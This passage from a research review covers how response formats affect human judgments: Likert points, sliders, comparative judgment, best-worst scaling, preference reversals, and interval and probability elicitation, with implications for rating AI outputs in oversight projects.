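A larger, more recent study found partly different results. Yang, Sung and Chou (2026), in *How continuous is continuous enough?*, gave a career-interest test to 3,434 Taiwanese students in ten formats, from five points to a continuous line. On the least reliable of the test's six parts, reliability rose from 0.63 with five points to 0.73 with seven and 0.77 with nine. It stayed between 0.76 and 0.80 from 10 to 20 points, then reached 0.84 with both 101 points and the line. The gains slowed between seven and eight points but didn't stop.

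The method behind these newer figures estimates how precisely a student's answers from a single session determine that student's position. Like Preston and Colman's retest, it would count a habit such as always answering near the top as reliable, so the extra reliability of very fine scales could come from finer opinions or from habits in using the line. It also cannot detect random changes from one week to the next because, unlike the retest, it has no second session.

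Simulations by Yang, Sung and Chou suggest that the number of points on a scale matters most when there are few judgments to combine. Going from three points to a continuous scale raised reliability from 0.81 to 0.86 with 11 questions per person, but only from 0.967 to 0.977 with 61 questions. An AI output usually gets only a handful of ratings, so a very coarse scale would be a poor choice. There is reasonably good evidence for using about seven points, but whether to use many more is unsettled.

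The evidence on validity is even less settled. In *Does the Number of Response Categories Impact Validity Evidence in Self-Report Measures?*, Abulela and Khalaf reviewed the research and found inconsistent results. They recommend interviewing some prospective respondents about how they understand the options before finalizing the scale.

### Sliders

A slider offers a continuous scale, but its design can introduce errors. In the percentage experiment, people who dragged a marker missed by 3.7 points, compared with 2.7 for those who clicked on an empty line. Angelike and Reips also cite an earlier web survey in which the odds of quitting were almost seven times as high with sliders as with ordinary buttons. If the marker starts in the middle, an untouched slider looks the same as a deliberate middle answer.

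Sliders with no starting position do about as well as categories. Vollbracht, Ottenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Slider versus Likert scales*, randomly assigned 406 people to report their mood and related feelings on either a 101-point slider or a five-point scale, four times a day for three weeks. Both formats had labels only at the ends. Across 21,730 reports, the researchers found no significant difference in reliability or in how the answers related to other measures, such as stress.

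Scores from five-point scales and sliders aren't interchangeable. Vollbracht and colleagues describe earlier work in which the step from 1 to 2 on a five-point scale did not match the step from 0 to 20 on a slider. A project that changes its scale halfway through therefore can't merge the old and new scores just by rescaling one set linearly.

### Comparative judgment of school essays

Exam researchers have tested comparisons on longer material. In comparative judgment, teachers or other judges make pairwise choices between pieces of student work, and the Bradley-Terry model turns these into scores. Researchers usually report scale separation reliability, the estimated share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences:

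reliability = (variance of the scores − average squared error) / variance of the scores

If the scores have a variance of 4 and the average squared error is 0.6, reliability is 0.85.

Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalyzed 101 sets of comparisons, about three-quarters of them from education. They conclude that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. Each item then appears in about 20 comparisons, because every comparison involves two items. For 100 essays, this means 1,000 comparisons rather than all 4,950 possible pairs. But judges would read 2,000 essays, counting repeats, whereas two examiners who each marked the whole set would read 200.

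More comparisons help only if the judges share a standard. In three taste tests of coffee, ice cream and pizza, reliability stayed below 0.8 even with over 100 comparisons per item, probably because people like different things. The reliability formula can also miss disagreement between judges. In one session with nine novices it gave 0.76, but when Kinnear and colleagues repeatedly split the judges into two groups, the groups' scores typically correlated at only 0.26. The split-group figure is unstable with so few judges, but the gap is still a reason not to rely on the formula alone.

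### How adaptive pairing inflates reliability

To save effort, some systems use earlier results to choose each new pair, so judges mostly compare essays that seem similar in quality. Whitehouse and Pollitt, in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, reported a reliability of 0.97 for 564 essays and 23 judges with this method. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, then showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce reliabilities above 0.8 from random data, where no essay is better than any other.

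The inflation arises because the system rarely rechecks lucky results. An essay that wins its first comparisons by chance is then paired with other winners and seldom with the losers again. The model therefore estimates the distance between top and bottom by adding up the steps between them. Suppose that in a chain of six essays, each beats the next in three out of four comparisons. Each step is worth ln 3, or about 1.1 points, so the first essay ends up 5.5 points above the last. The model predicts that the first would beat the last in 99.6% of comparisons, although no judge has ever compared them. In this way, chance wins make the variance of the scores grow faster than the estimated error.

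Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, found the same problem with real exam essays. They had judges compare every possible pair in a subset of the essays, which showed how far the adaptive scale had stretched. In the final published figures, the adaptive study's reliability fell from 0.97 to 0.84 after correction. The corrected value means that real differences account for about five times as much variance as error does, rather than about 32 times.

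A parallel study without adaptive pairing had a reliability of 0.72, but its scores correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks. The adaptive study's corrected reliability was higher, but its scores were thus no more valid. Leaderboards and labeling projects that adaptively choose which AI outputs to compare could overstate their reliability in the same way.

### Best-worst scaling

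Best-worst scaling gets more information from each judgment. The rater sees several items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. If A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D. These two choices order five of the six pairs, all except B and C. An item's score is the percentage of times raters picked it as best minus the percentage they picked it as worst.

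Comparing every pair of 50 faces takes 1,225 trials. In *Best-Worst Scaling Improves Measurement of First Impressions*, Burton, Burton and colleagues (2019) scored 50 faces with only 50 best-worst trials. When averaged across participants, the results correlated almost perfectly with ordinary ratings, so the two formats seem to measure the same thing for simple impressions.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad ran the most direct test of best-worst scaling against ratings. They collected about 64,000 annotations in each format for 3,207 words and phrases, counting one best-worst trial as one annotation. They then randomly split each format's annotations in half and compared the rankings from the two halves. The rankings correlated at 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings.

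The gap was much wider for positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlations were 0.79 and 0.17. These phrases all sit in a narrow part of the scale, where ordinary rating noise can easily be larger than the differences between them. The two formats also produced almost unrelated orders for these phrases, even though their results correlated at 0.93 over the whole list. The experiment had no independent standard to show which order was right.

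Best-worst scaling reached a reliability of 0.95 with three annotations per term, whereas ratings needed ten. Kiritchenko and Mohammad present this as a saving of 70%, but each best-worst annotation requires reading four terms, so three annotations per term take 12 readings, compared with 10 for the ratings. Reading a word takes almost no time, so the saving was probably real in their study. If the items were long AI-written reports, reading would take most of the time and the saving could disappear.

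Full rankings also settle the order of the middle items, but they force people to order options they feel much the same about. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* (Liang, Glover and Hawkins, 2026) reports three experiments in which people repeated their best-worst answers more consistently than their rankings, even when only minutes had passed.

### What comparisons cost

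*Threshold Determination Using Extensions of Best-Worst Scaling* (2021) points out that comparisons give only relative scores, so a company that uses them to test advertising slogans won't learn whether any slogan is acceptable. One remedy is to include an item whose acceptability is known and see which of the others score above or below it.

Choices can also be intransitive, meaning that someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The psychologist Amos Tversky produced such cycles in 1969 with a series of gambles. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble had a slightly better chance of winning and a prize 25 cents smaller, ending with an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. When choosing between neighboring gambles, some participants ignored the small difference in the chance of winning and took the larger prize. But they chose the last gamble over the first, because the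 difference in the chance of winning was then too big to ignore.

Tversky had picked these eight participants from a group of 18 because they seemed prone to the pattern. In 2011 Michel Regenwetter and colleagues reanalyzed such experiments and concluded that most of the data fit transitive preferences that vary from moment to moment. Chance alone also creates many cycles. If a rater flips a coin for each pair among three equally good outputs, two of the eight possible results are cycles. A cycle is therefore weak evidence about the rater's preferences unless it recurs. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent a recurring cycle, because no set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. If the three preferences are equally strong, the model would give all three outputs the same score.

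Seeing an alternative can change what people notice about an option. In a 1996 experiment by the psychologist Christopher Hsee, one music dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while another had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one of them offered more for the intact dictionary, about $24 compared with $20. People who saw both offered more for the larger one, $27 compared with $19. The number of entries is easier to judge in a comparison, because few people know whether 10,000 is a lot for a music dictionary.

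In the earlier rental contract example, a rater who sees only the short summary may not realize that it leaves out the notice period. The omission is easier to spot when the longer summary is shown beside it. Comparison can also exaggerate differences that would hardly matter to a user who reads a single answer, such as a slightly friendlier tone.

In 1982, the marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed that people choose one of two options more often when a third is added that is clearly worse than that option but not clearly worse than its rival. This decoy effect can't occur when people compare only two outputs, but it could affect rankings and best-worst trials with several outputs.

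### Preference reversals

So far, most of these errors could in principle come from noise or habit around a stable opinion. Preference reversals are evidence that the response format can change the judgment itself. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets like this one:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% for $4 | 1% for $1 | $3.95 |
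| Long shot | 33% for $16 | 67% for $2 | $3.94 |

Participants first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Many chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Of the 173 participants in the first experiment, 73% did so in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Carelessness would cause mistakes in both directions, but 83% never chose the long shot and then put a higher price on the safe bet.

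The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that preference reversals came from poor experimental methods, such as not using real stakes. In 1979 they repeated the experiment with careful controls and real money, and still found the reversals.

The most likely explanation for these reversals is that people asked to price a bet start from the prize, because both are amounts of money, and adjust too little for the odds. They give the odds more weight when they choose between bets. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested this in 1990 by also offering a fixed sum of cash that lay between the prices a person had given the two bets. Someone who had priced the long shot above that sum but then preferred the cash had evidently priced it too high. Overpricing the long shot accounted for about two-thirds of the reversals, and intransitive choices for only about a tenth. However, the test uses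 people's choices to judge their prices, so it can't show that the choices were sound.

Collecting more data doesn't remove a reversal between scores and comparisons. If scoring draws labelers' attention to one feature of an output and comparing draws it to another, averaging a thousand judgments of each kind will give two precise but conflicting rankings. The effect of format on attention also complicates Whitfill and Slocum's proposal to ask labelers how much money an improvement is worth, because a money scale can change which features they weigh most.

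### Applying the results to AI oversight

In the better experiments, researchers randomly assign people to different formats and have them judge the same items, so they can attribute differences in the judgments to the format. Response styles and context effects arise when people turn an opinion into a number, and there's no obvious reason why people who rate chatbots would be free of them. It's harder to predict how much a better format would help, because most of the items in these experiments were so simple that raters hardly ever misunderstood them.

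Suppose the noise in a judgment has two independent parts, one from misunderstanding the item and one from reporting the opinion. For single words, suppose their variances are 1 and 3. A format that halves the reporting variance then cuts the total from 4 to 2.5, or by 38%. For a long technical report, the variance from misunderstanding might be 9, with the reporting variance still 3. The same format would then cut the total from 12 to 10.5, or by only 13%, because a better format doesn't correct errors such as overlooking a fabricated reference.

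School essays are closer to AI outputs in length, but an experienced teacher can usually see how well a student writes, whereas an AI answer can be well written and wrong. Comparing it with a second answer may expose the error if the two contradict each other, but not if both make the same mistake. Vitello and Bramley could check the results only against another expert's marks. Finding out how the formats perform when a well-written answer is wrong requires studies with AI outputs and independently verified answers.

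The published reliabilities also come from averaging many judgments, while most preference datasets contain a single comparison per pair. In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's experiment, ratings had a reliability of 0.95 with ten ratings per item. Under the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts how reliability changes with the number of judgments, this corresponds to about 0.66 with one rating per item, and those raters were judging only words and short phrases.

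## Forecasting experiments on intervals and probabilities

Unlike a single score, an interval or a probability can show doubt, but only if people can put their doubts into numbers. Researchers have mostly tested whether people can do this with general-knowledge questions and forecasts, such as a country's population or next month's temperature, because they can use the right answers to check whether people knew as much as they claimed.

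### Format dependence

*Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) traces the classic finding that people's intervals are too narrow to Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, who asked students in the 1960s for intervals they were 98% sure contained the true value. If the students had been well calibrated, 2% of the intervals would have missed the true value, but 42% did. Warnings did little to make people widen their intervals.

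People look much less overconfident when they judge the probability of a statement, such as "Burma has more than 10 million inhabitants", than when they produce an interval for the number. Psychologists call this format dependence. The same belief can seem well calibrated or badly overconfident, depending on the response format. Peter Juslin, Pia Wennerholm and Henrik Olsson documented the effect in 1999 by comparing probabilities for single statements with intervals that people produced. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003) report in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* that intervals people call 100% certain often contain only about 40% of the true values.

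Hansson and colleagues compared the formats on identical intervals, since a question about one limit differs from a question about two. Twenty students produced intervals for the populations of randomly chosen countries, at confidence levels of 50%, 75% and 100%. Twenty others judged the probability that each of these intervals contained the true figure. On average, their probabilities were about 10 percentage points too high, a significantly smaller error than that of the students who produced the intervals. When the second group then produced their own intervals, they were about as overconfident as the first group.

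Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, report two more experiments in which overconfidence almost disappeared when people evaluated intervals instead of producing them. They turned this into a procedure, which Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) describe in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*. A computer shows an interval, and the person judges the chance that it contains the answer. If the judged chance is above the target, say 90%, the computer narrows the next interval, and if it is below the target, the computer widens it. This continues until the judged chance matches the target. The final intervals were less overprecise than intervals people produced directly, but the improvement vanished when people went back to the ordinary format.

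### The sampling explanation

Juslin, Winman and Hansson explain format dependence with the naïve sampling model, most fully in *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007). In this model, people accurately report what they remember, but they treat a few remembered examples as if they represented all cases.

Someone estimating Burma's population recalls that Burma is in Asia, then recalls the populations of a few other Asian countries. If the question asks for an interval, they base its limits on these examples. If the question supplies an interval, they report the share of the examples inside it as the probability.

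Suppose they remember three countries and give the range from the smallest to the largest as their 100% interval. Burma and the three others make four countries. If nothing sets Burma apart, it is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, the second largest or the largest of them. It falls inside the interval in only two of these four cases, so an interval that feels certain is right half the time. With n remembered countries, the chance is

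(n − 1) / (n + 1)

which is 60% for four countries and 75% for seven. A person would have to remember 19 countries for the range to contain the answer 90% of the time. Hansson and colleagues simulated the process with real data on 188 countries and also found that samples of three produced 100% intervals with a hit rate of about half. (The hit rate is the share of intervals that contain the true value.)

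A second person, who remembers three other countries, now judges the same interval. On average, half of these countries will lie inside it, so this person's answers will average 50%, which is correct. A proportion measured in a small sample is right on average, though any single answer may be far off. But the range of a small sample is nearly always too narrow, because the sample seldom includes the extremes.

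Narrower intervals have the same problem. With four remembered examples, a 50% interval contains about 39% of the true values because small samples are less spread out than the population they come from. The sample's center also usually differs from the population's, which lowers the figure to 34%.

The argument depends on the second person drawing on different memories. Someone who recalled the same three countries would find all of them inside the interval and answer 100%. Hansson and colleagues suggest that overlapping memories could explain why their second group was still somewhat overconfident. Because the students judged intervals that other people had produced, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the format from that of a fresh opinion. For AI oversight, this suggests having one rater judge another's interval, though this would help little if both raters relied on the same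 misleading source.

The model also implies that people who know more should be better calibrated, but the evidence is mixed. Yaniv and Foster cite a study of business managers whose 90% intervals, on questions from their own industries, had hit rates between 38% and 58%, much like those of laypeople. Expertise may still have helped, since experts who make smaller errors but give narrower intervals can have the same hit rate as laypeople.

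### Asking for each bound separately

If people search their memories too little, asking more questions might make them search more. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman tested this in 2004. Instead of requesting an 80% interval, they asked for one number with a 90% chance of being below the truth and another with a 90% chance of being above it. Together, the two numbers form an 80% interval. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an essay co-written by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern, reports hit rates of 39% for intervals requested as a range and 57% for those requested as two bounds. Asking one extra question therefore reduced the gap between the hit rate and the 80% target by almost half.

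The benefit isn't reliable, though. In an experiment on temperature forecasts, Haran and colleagues found that 90% intervals had a hit rate of 74% whichever way they asked. Asking for separate bounds produced wider intervals on average (33°F compared with 24°F), partly because a few people gave extremely low or high values, which did little to raise the overall hit rate.

### Accuracy and informativeness

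People may also give narrow intervals because wide ones seem useless. In a 1995 study by Yaniv and Foster, people compared two estimates of the number of United Nations members in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300". Even after learning that the correct answer was 159, 90% preferred the first estimate, although only the second contained that number.

Yaniv and Foster then asked whether people who give estimates make the same trade. They put 42 general-knowledge questions to three groups of about 44 students each. The first group answered as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, and could choose coarse or fine scales, such as centuries, decades or single years. The second gave 95% intervals, and the third gave a best guess with a margin of error.

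The hit rates were 55%, 43% and 45%. The first figure falls to 46% if we exclude answers on the coarsest scale, which covered every possibility and so couldn't be wrong. Interval widths did not differ significantly between the groups. Students who had to be 95% sure gave intervals about as wide as students who imagined chatting with a friend, which suggests that the stated confidence level had almost no influence on interval width.

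The interval widths were still informative. If the students had answered every question on the finest scale, they would have been right 5% of the time, but when they chose that scale themselves, they were right 56% of the time. They evidently knew which questions they could answer precisely. A project that collects interval responses could therefore use the widths to find the judgments that most need review, without relying on the stated 95% confidence level.

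If people avoid wide intervals for social reasons, changing the question or the incentives should reduce overconfidence. Cesarini, Sandewall and Johannesson (2003) tested both changes in *Confidence Interval Estimation Tasks and the Economics of Overconfidence*. They asked frequency questions, such as how many of ten intervals contain the right answer, instead of asking for a confidence level for each interval, and they paid participants for accuracy. Together, these changes reduced measured overconfidence by about 65%. Cesarini and colleagues conclude that much of the overconfidence in interval experiments is an artifact of the response format.

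Frequency questions have their own bias, however. In *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* (2014), 213 residents of Uppsala, Sweden, judged whether 100 geography statements were true and rated their confidence in each answer. They were right 67% of the time with an average confidence of about 70%, so they were only slightly overconfident. But when they then estimated how many answers they had got right, the average estimate was 51, well below the actual 67. The same tendency to give low counts may explain some of the 65% reduction.

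### Scoring an interval that is right half the time

In his dissertation, Uriel Haran puts the typical hit rate of 90% intervals at about 50%. The Brier score shows how costly this is if each interval counts as a claim that is 90% likely to be true. The claim scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 when the interval contains the truth and 0.9² = 0.81 when it doesn't, so the average is

0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.41

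That is worse than the 0.25 that comes from always answering "50%".

This calculation ignores width, and a person could score very well by answering "between 0 and 100%" every time. The interval score, which goes back to work by the statistician Robert Winkler in 1972, takes width into account. For a 90% interval it is

width + 20 × distance by which the truth lies outside

and lower scores are better. The factor of 20 makes honesty the best policy. Moving one end of the interval outward by a point adds 1 to the score, but saves 20 whenever the truth lies further out on that side. The move is worthwhile as long as the chance of this is above 5%. The best interval therefore leaves 5% on each side, which makes it a 90% interval.

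Suppose an auditor estimates what percentage of a chatbot's answers contain errors, for many sets of questions. The estimates are off by an amount that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Intervals that extend 6.7 points either side of the estimate contain the truth half the time. To contain it 90% of the time, they would have to extend 16.4 points either side.

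| Interval | Hit rate | Average width | Average penalty | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess ± 6.7 points | 50% | 13 | 60 | 73 |
| Guess ± 16.4 points | 90% | 33 | 8 | 41 |
| 0 to 100% | 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The auditor should make the intervals about 2.4 times as wide. Real errors can require much more widening, because some guesses are very far off. If errors had followed a bell curve, the students who gave 95% intervals to Yaniv and Foster would have needed to widen them by a factor of 3.5. The median student actually needed a factor of 17, and nobody needed less than 5. Someone who put the population of the United States between 200 and 260 million would have to say 80 to 380 million with a factor of 5, and zero to 740 million with a factor of 17. An interval that wide is almost useless, which helps explain why people resist giving it.

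The essay written with Mandelkern defends trading some accuracy for information, and adds that most interval studies don't reward people in a way that makes an honest interval their best answer. Paying participants according to the interval score would meet that objection, but the scoring rule would only influence those who understood it.

### Spreading probability over bins

Haran and colleagues proposed a distributional response format, in which people assign probabilities to bins of possible answers instead of giving an interval. A computer then calculates the 90% interval, starting with the most probable bin and adding neighboring ones. For example, if someone assigns 8% to 41–50, 23% to 51–60, 48% to 61–70 and 21% to 71–80, the three most probable bins total 92%. The computer trims the 71–80 bin slightly to reach 90%, so the interval runs from 51 to about 79.

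In three experiments, these computed intervals had higher hit rates than 90% intervals that people gave directly.

| What people estimated | Participants | Hit rate of direct 90% intervals | Hit rate of 90% intervals from bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington a month ahead | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years when US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

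The experiment on presidents is the most informative because it had 16 different correct answers. In each temperature experiment, everyone forecast nearly the same quantity, so the hit rate depended heavily on whether the weather turned out to be unusual. The intervals from bins contained the correct answer more often chiefly because they were wider, averaging 36 years for the presidents, compared with 18. They weren't centered any closer to the correct answer.

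The number of bins on the form also affected the answers. In the Washington experiment, people given 20 bins spread their probabilities over 6.4 of them on average, while people given 10 bins used 4.2. Since the bins in the 20-bin form were half as wide, people who used it reported less uncertainty about the same temperature.

In *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* (2022), Hu and Simmons questioned whether the method makes people less confident. People shown a row of empty bins may feel obliged to put a few points in each, even those for values they consider impossible. This widens the computed interval without changing what they believe. A fair test has to measure confidence the same way for everyone, which the earlier experiments did not do.

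In ten preregistered studies, Hu and Simmons had people make a best guess and then report how confident they were in it. A random subset also filled in a distribution. One study asked American football fans how many points a team would score. Their guesses were within five points of the result 38% of the time, although they put the chance at 60% on average. Compared with giving only a guess, filling in a distribution raised that estimate by about 4 percentage points and raised confidence by 0.6 points on a nine-point scale. Across all the studies with such a comparison, the effect was small but nearly always in the same direction. People also became more confident when they filled in the distribution before guessing.

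Later studies looked for the cause. Some participants only ticked the ranges that might contain the answer, which is similar to giving a response set. This slightly lowered their confidence in one study and made no significant difference in two others. Confidence rose when participants ticked the possible ranges and then assigned probabilities. Considering many outcomes therefore does not explain the increase. Hu and Simmons suggest that people put most of the probability near their own guess and then take the result as confirmation.

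The two teams disagree mainly because they measured different things. Haran and colleagues measured the width of the recorded interval, while Hu and Simmons measured how sure people felt about their guess. Both rose together for Hu and Simmons, who found that intervals from bins were usually wider than direct ones. Their results also support the suspicion about empty bins. More than 60% of the participants who first ticked the possible ranges went on to give some probability to a range they had not ticked.

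Studies disagree about whether using bins has a lasting effect. Haran and colleagues found that when people had used bins for earlier questions, the intervals they later stated directly were about five years wider, and concluded that bins train people to consider more values. Hu and Simmons ran what they regard as a cleaner test and could not reproduce the effect.

For an oversight project, the choice of format depends on how the responses will be used. If software combines the distributions, the wider intervals are useful, whatever the raters felt. Some of the extra width may be padding, though, and adding the same padding to easy and hard items doesn't help distinguish them. If raters decide whether to escalate a case after filling in a distribution, filling it in could make them more certain of their first impression. Hu and Simmons recruited members of the public online, so experts might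 react differently.

### Interfaces for drawing a distribution

Filling in many rows of sliders is tedious, so researchers have looked for easier ways to enter a distribution. In an influential 2014 test, Daniel Goldstein and David Rothschild controlled which numbers each participant saw, so the correct distribution was known. Some participants then answered direct questions about the distribution, such as its average or the limits of an interval. Others built the whole distribution on screen, and the researchers calculated the same quantities from what they built. The calculated answers were more accurate than the direct ones, both for individuals and for the group as a whole.

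Paolo Crosetto and Thomas de Haan compared several interfaces in 2023, including text boxes, sliders and a ready-made curve that users could adjust, similar to one on a popular forecasting site. Their own design let people click and drag to draw any shape. It was the fastest and most accurate, and participants found it the least frustrating.

In both experiments, people reported information that the researchers had just given them. This isolates errors in recording, as does the task of marking a given percentage on a line. It doesn't test whether people know how uncertain they should be, and a better drawing tool will record an overconfident belief as accurately as a sound one.

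### Numeracy and answers of 50%

Few people report probabilities in everyday life, and some find it much harder than others. The Uppsala study measured numeracy, the ability to understand and work with numbers, using three established tests. On average, only the less numerate half of the participants were overconfident. The link between numeracy and overconfidence remained after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, abstract reasoning and knowledge of geography.

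The proposed explanation is that less numerate people perceive the probability scale unevenly. The study describes this with a formula in which a person perceives a stated probability p as

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

where k is 1 for someone who perceives the scale accurately and lower for someone who doesn't. With a k of 0.5, a stated 90% feels like 75%. A person who is 75% sure will then mark 90% on the form, and will look overconfident even though the underlying judgment was sound. The results fit this account, because the answers of less numerate people followed their accuracy in a less linear way. But the study only observed differences between people, so it can't establish that numeracy caused them.

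An answer of 50% is especially hard to interpret. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that many people who give it mean "fifty-fifty" in the sense of having no idea. Suppose raters estimate the chance that an output is harmful, and the true figure is 8%. If 70% of them answer 8% and the rest write 50% because they don't know, the average is

0.7 × 8% + 0.3 × 50% = 20.6%

and the output looks more than twice as risky as anyone believes. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues found fewer such answers when people marked a scale from 0 to 100% than when they wrote a number in a blank space. A separate "don't know" option is another obvious remedy, although it also gives raters an easy way to skip hard cases.

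### Rounding and coarse probabilities

People also round the probabilities they report. In a 2010 study of a large US survey, Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari used each person's answers to other questions to infer how coarsely that person rounds. Someone who only ever answers 0, 50 or 100% probably means something vaguer by "50%" than someone who has also answered 37%. Manski and Molinari treat rounded answers as ranges, which are wider for people who round more.

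Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues found in 2018 that rounding forecasters' probabilities discarded useful information. They rounded 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world politics to match verbal categories, including the phrases that US intelligence analysts are supposed to use, such as "likely", and scored them again. Accuracy consistently fell, even when they set aside extreme forecasts or used a different scoring rule.

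The damage is greatest for rare events. Suppose an outcome has a 1% chance and the form offers seven equal categories, each of which counts as its midpoint. The lowest category then stands for 7.1%. The expected Brier score rises from 0.0099 to

0.0099 + (0.071 − 0.01)² = 0.0137

which is 38% worse. A forecast of 45% that becomes 50% is only 1% worse. Seven points may be enough for rating a restaurant, but on this seven-category form a rater couldn't distinguish a 1% risk of serious harm from a 10% risk.

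The forecasters in the tournament were unusually motivated and received regular scores. A coarse scale would lose no information from raters who don't make finer distinctions, so a project should check whether a finer scale improves accuracy before adopting one.

### What training and feedback change

In 1980, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff ran one of the most intensive training experiments. Participants made 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after every session. They improved considerably, but nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The gains carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

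Short courses can also help. In the same series of forecasting tournaments, Welton Chang and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to a training module that took less than an hour and taught habits such as starting from how often similar events have happened in the past. Over four years, the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11% better than untrained forecasters' scores.

Feedback also improves interval forecasts. In *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions* (2004), forecasters started out overconfident but became significantly better calibrated once they saw their results. They seem to have learned how much random variation the data contained, rather than just making every interval very wide.

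Many people can therefore learn calibration quickly, at least for one kind of question. Most interval experiments test people who have never used the format and receive no feedback, so the hit rates are those of beginners. A project that trains its raters can expect better hit rates, but given the results on transfer, it should train them on the material they will judge.

### Judgments that never resolve

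Feedback on a judgment requires an outcome to compare it with. A temperature forecast can be checked within a month, and a rater who says there is a 70% chance that a program contains a bug can run the program and see. Many oversight judgments, such as helpfulness scores, can never be checked this way, and expert estimates of AI risk may not be checkable for decades, if ever. Raters could therefore keep giving intervals that are far too narrow without anyone noticing.

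Projects can mix in items with verified answers, such as summaries with planted factual errors, to train and score reviewers. But calibration on planted errors may not carry over to judgments of tone or helpfulness, just as it didn't for some of the tasks tested in 1980. The meaning of an interval can also change. A range of 4 to 6 for helpfulness may reflect doubt about the summary or about what "helpful" means, and knowing more about the summary would reduce only the first kind of doubt.

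Another option is to turn the judgment into a forecast of other people's opinions. Several of Hu and Simmons's studies did this with everyday preferences, such as the percentage of respondents who would choose Thanksgiving over Christmas. These questions resolve as soon as the survey ends, and people answer them with far too much confidence. In one study, guesses were within five percentage points of the true share only 17% of the time, while participants in a similar study put the chance at around 50%. Raters could likewise forecast what share of a larger panel will call an answer toxic, then learn from the result. However, they would be learning to predict the panel's opinions, so if the panel is impressed by long or confident answers, well-calibrated raters will predict that too.

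## Annotation studies in which raters report their uncertainty

Researchers have asked people who label or judge data to give ranges, probabilities or confidence levels instead of single answers. Some studies build a known amount of uncertainty into the items and check whether the answers reflect it. Others check whether the answers help train a model or identify the judgments most likely to be wrong.

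### Drawing a range on a scale

Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell (2020), in *Capturing Richer Information*, tested a survey scale on which people answer with an interval by drawing an ellipse around part of a line. The ends of the ellipse mark the ends of the interval. Brief instructions told the 40 participants, many from the University of Nottingham, to draw a wider ellipse if their answer was more uncertain, varied or vague. They then answered 63 questions on a touchscreen.

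In the easiest part, raters copied ranges from a chart of pets' lifespans, such as 8 to 12 years for a large dog. The widths they drew correlated with the true widths at 0.89 on average, so they could use the scale.

In other questions, which had no range to copy, participants rated how well 12 adjectives described them, including common words ("lazy"), rare ones ("indolent") and invented ones ("lombardistic"). Intervals were narrowest for common words and widest for invented ones. About half of the answers for rare words and most of those for invented words covered the entire scale. A few people marked only the midpoint for an invented word, which looks the same as a neutral answer.

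The scale revealed ambiguity only when people noticed it. One question was what happens to a recycling rate of 10% if it increases by 50%. Some participants answered 15% and others 60%, but only a minority drew a range that included both. In an oversight project, wide intervals could therefore be a sign of an unclear instruction, but narrow ones wouldn't prove that raters had understood it the same way.

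The survey took 30 to 40 minutes, or about half a minute per question. Nobody answered the same questions with point ratings, so how much time the intervals added is unknown. Participants rated the format 4.5 out of 5 overall and 4.2 for ease of use, though they had no other format to compare it with.

### Unsure raters and varied items

A wide interval can mean that the rater doesn't know the answer or that the item has no single answer. Ellerby and colleagues varied these two causes separately by showing participants five rows of seven marbles and asking how many marbles in each row were blue. They hid some of the marbles to make participants unsure, and put different numbers of blue marbles in different rows so that no single number was correct. If the rows contain between two and five blue marbles, "two to five" is the complete answer, and a participant who can see every marble can give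 it without any doubt.

Interval widths grew almost one for one with the visible differences between rows, but only about 0.8 for one with the share of hidden marbles. With six marbles hidden in each row and no visible differences, the fitted model predicts an interval about 4.7 marbles wide, while the possible answers span six.

Ellerby and colleagues interpret this shortfall as the familiar overprecision. The evidence for that is weak because they never asked for an interval that covered every possibility. If each of six hidden marbles is equally likely to be blue or not, an interval only four marbles wide, from one to five, will contain the true number of hidden blue marbles in 97% of rows.

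In some sets, intervals became wider as the researchers uncovered more marbles, because participants discovered that the rows differed. Researchers who treat width as doubt would conclude that these participants had become less sure, although they had learned more. The ellipse doesn't record whether its width reflects doubt or known variation. A rater who gives a chatbot answer "3 to 6" may be unable to check a claim, or may know that the answer helps beginners but not experts. Sending the answer to a specialist would resolve only the unchecked claim. One remedy is to reserve intervals for doubt and use response sets for items with several reasonable answers.

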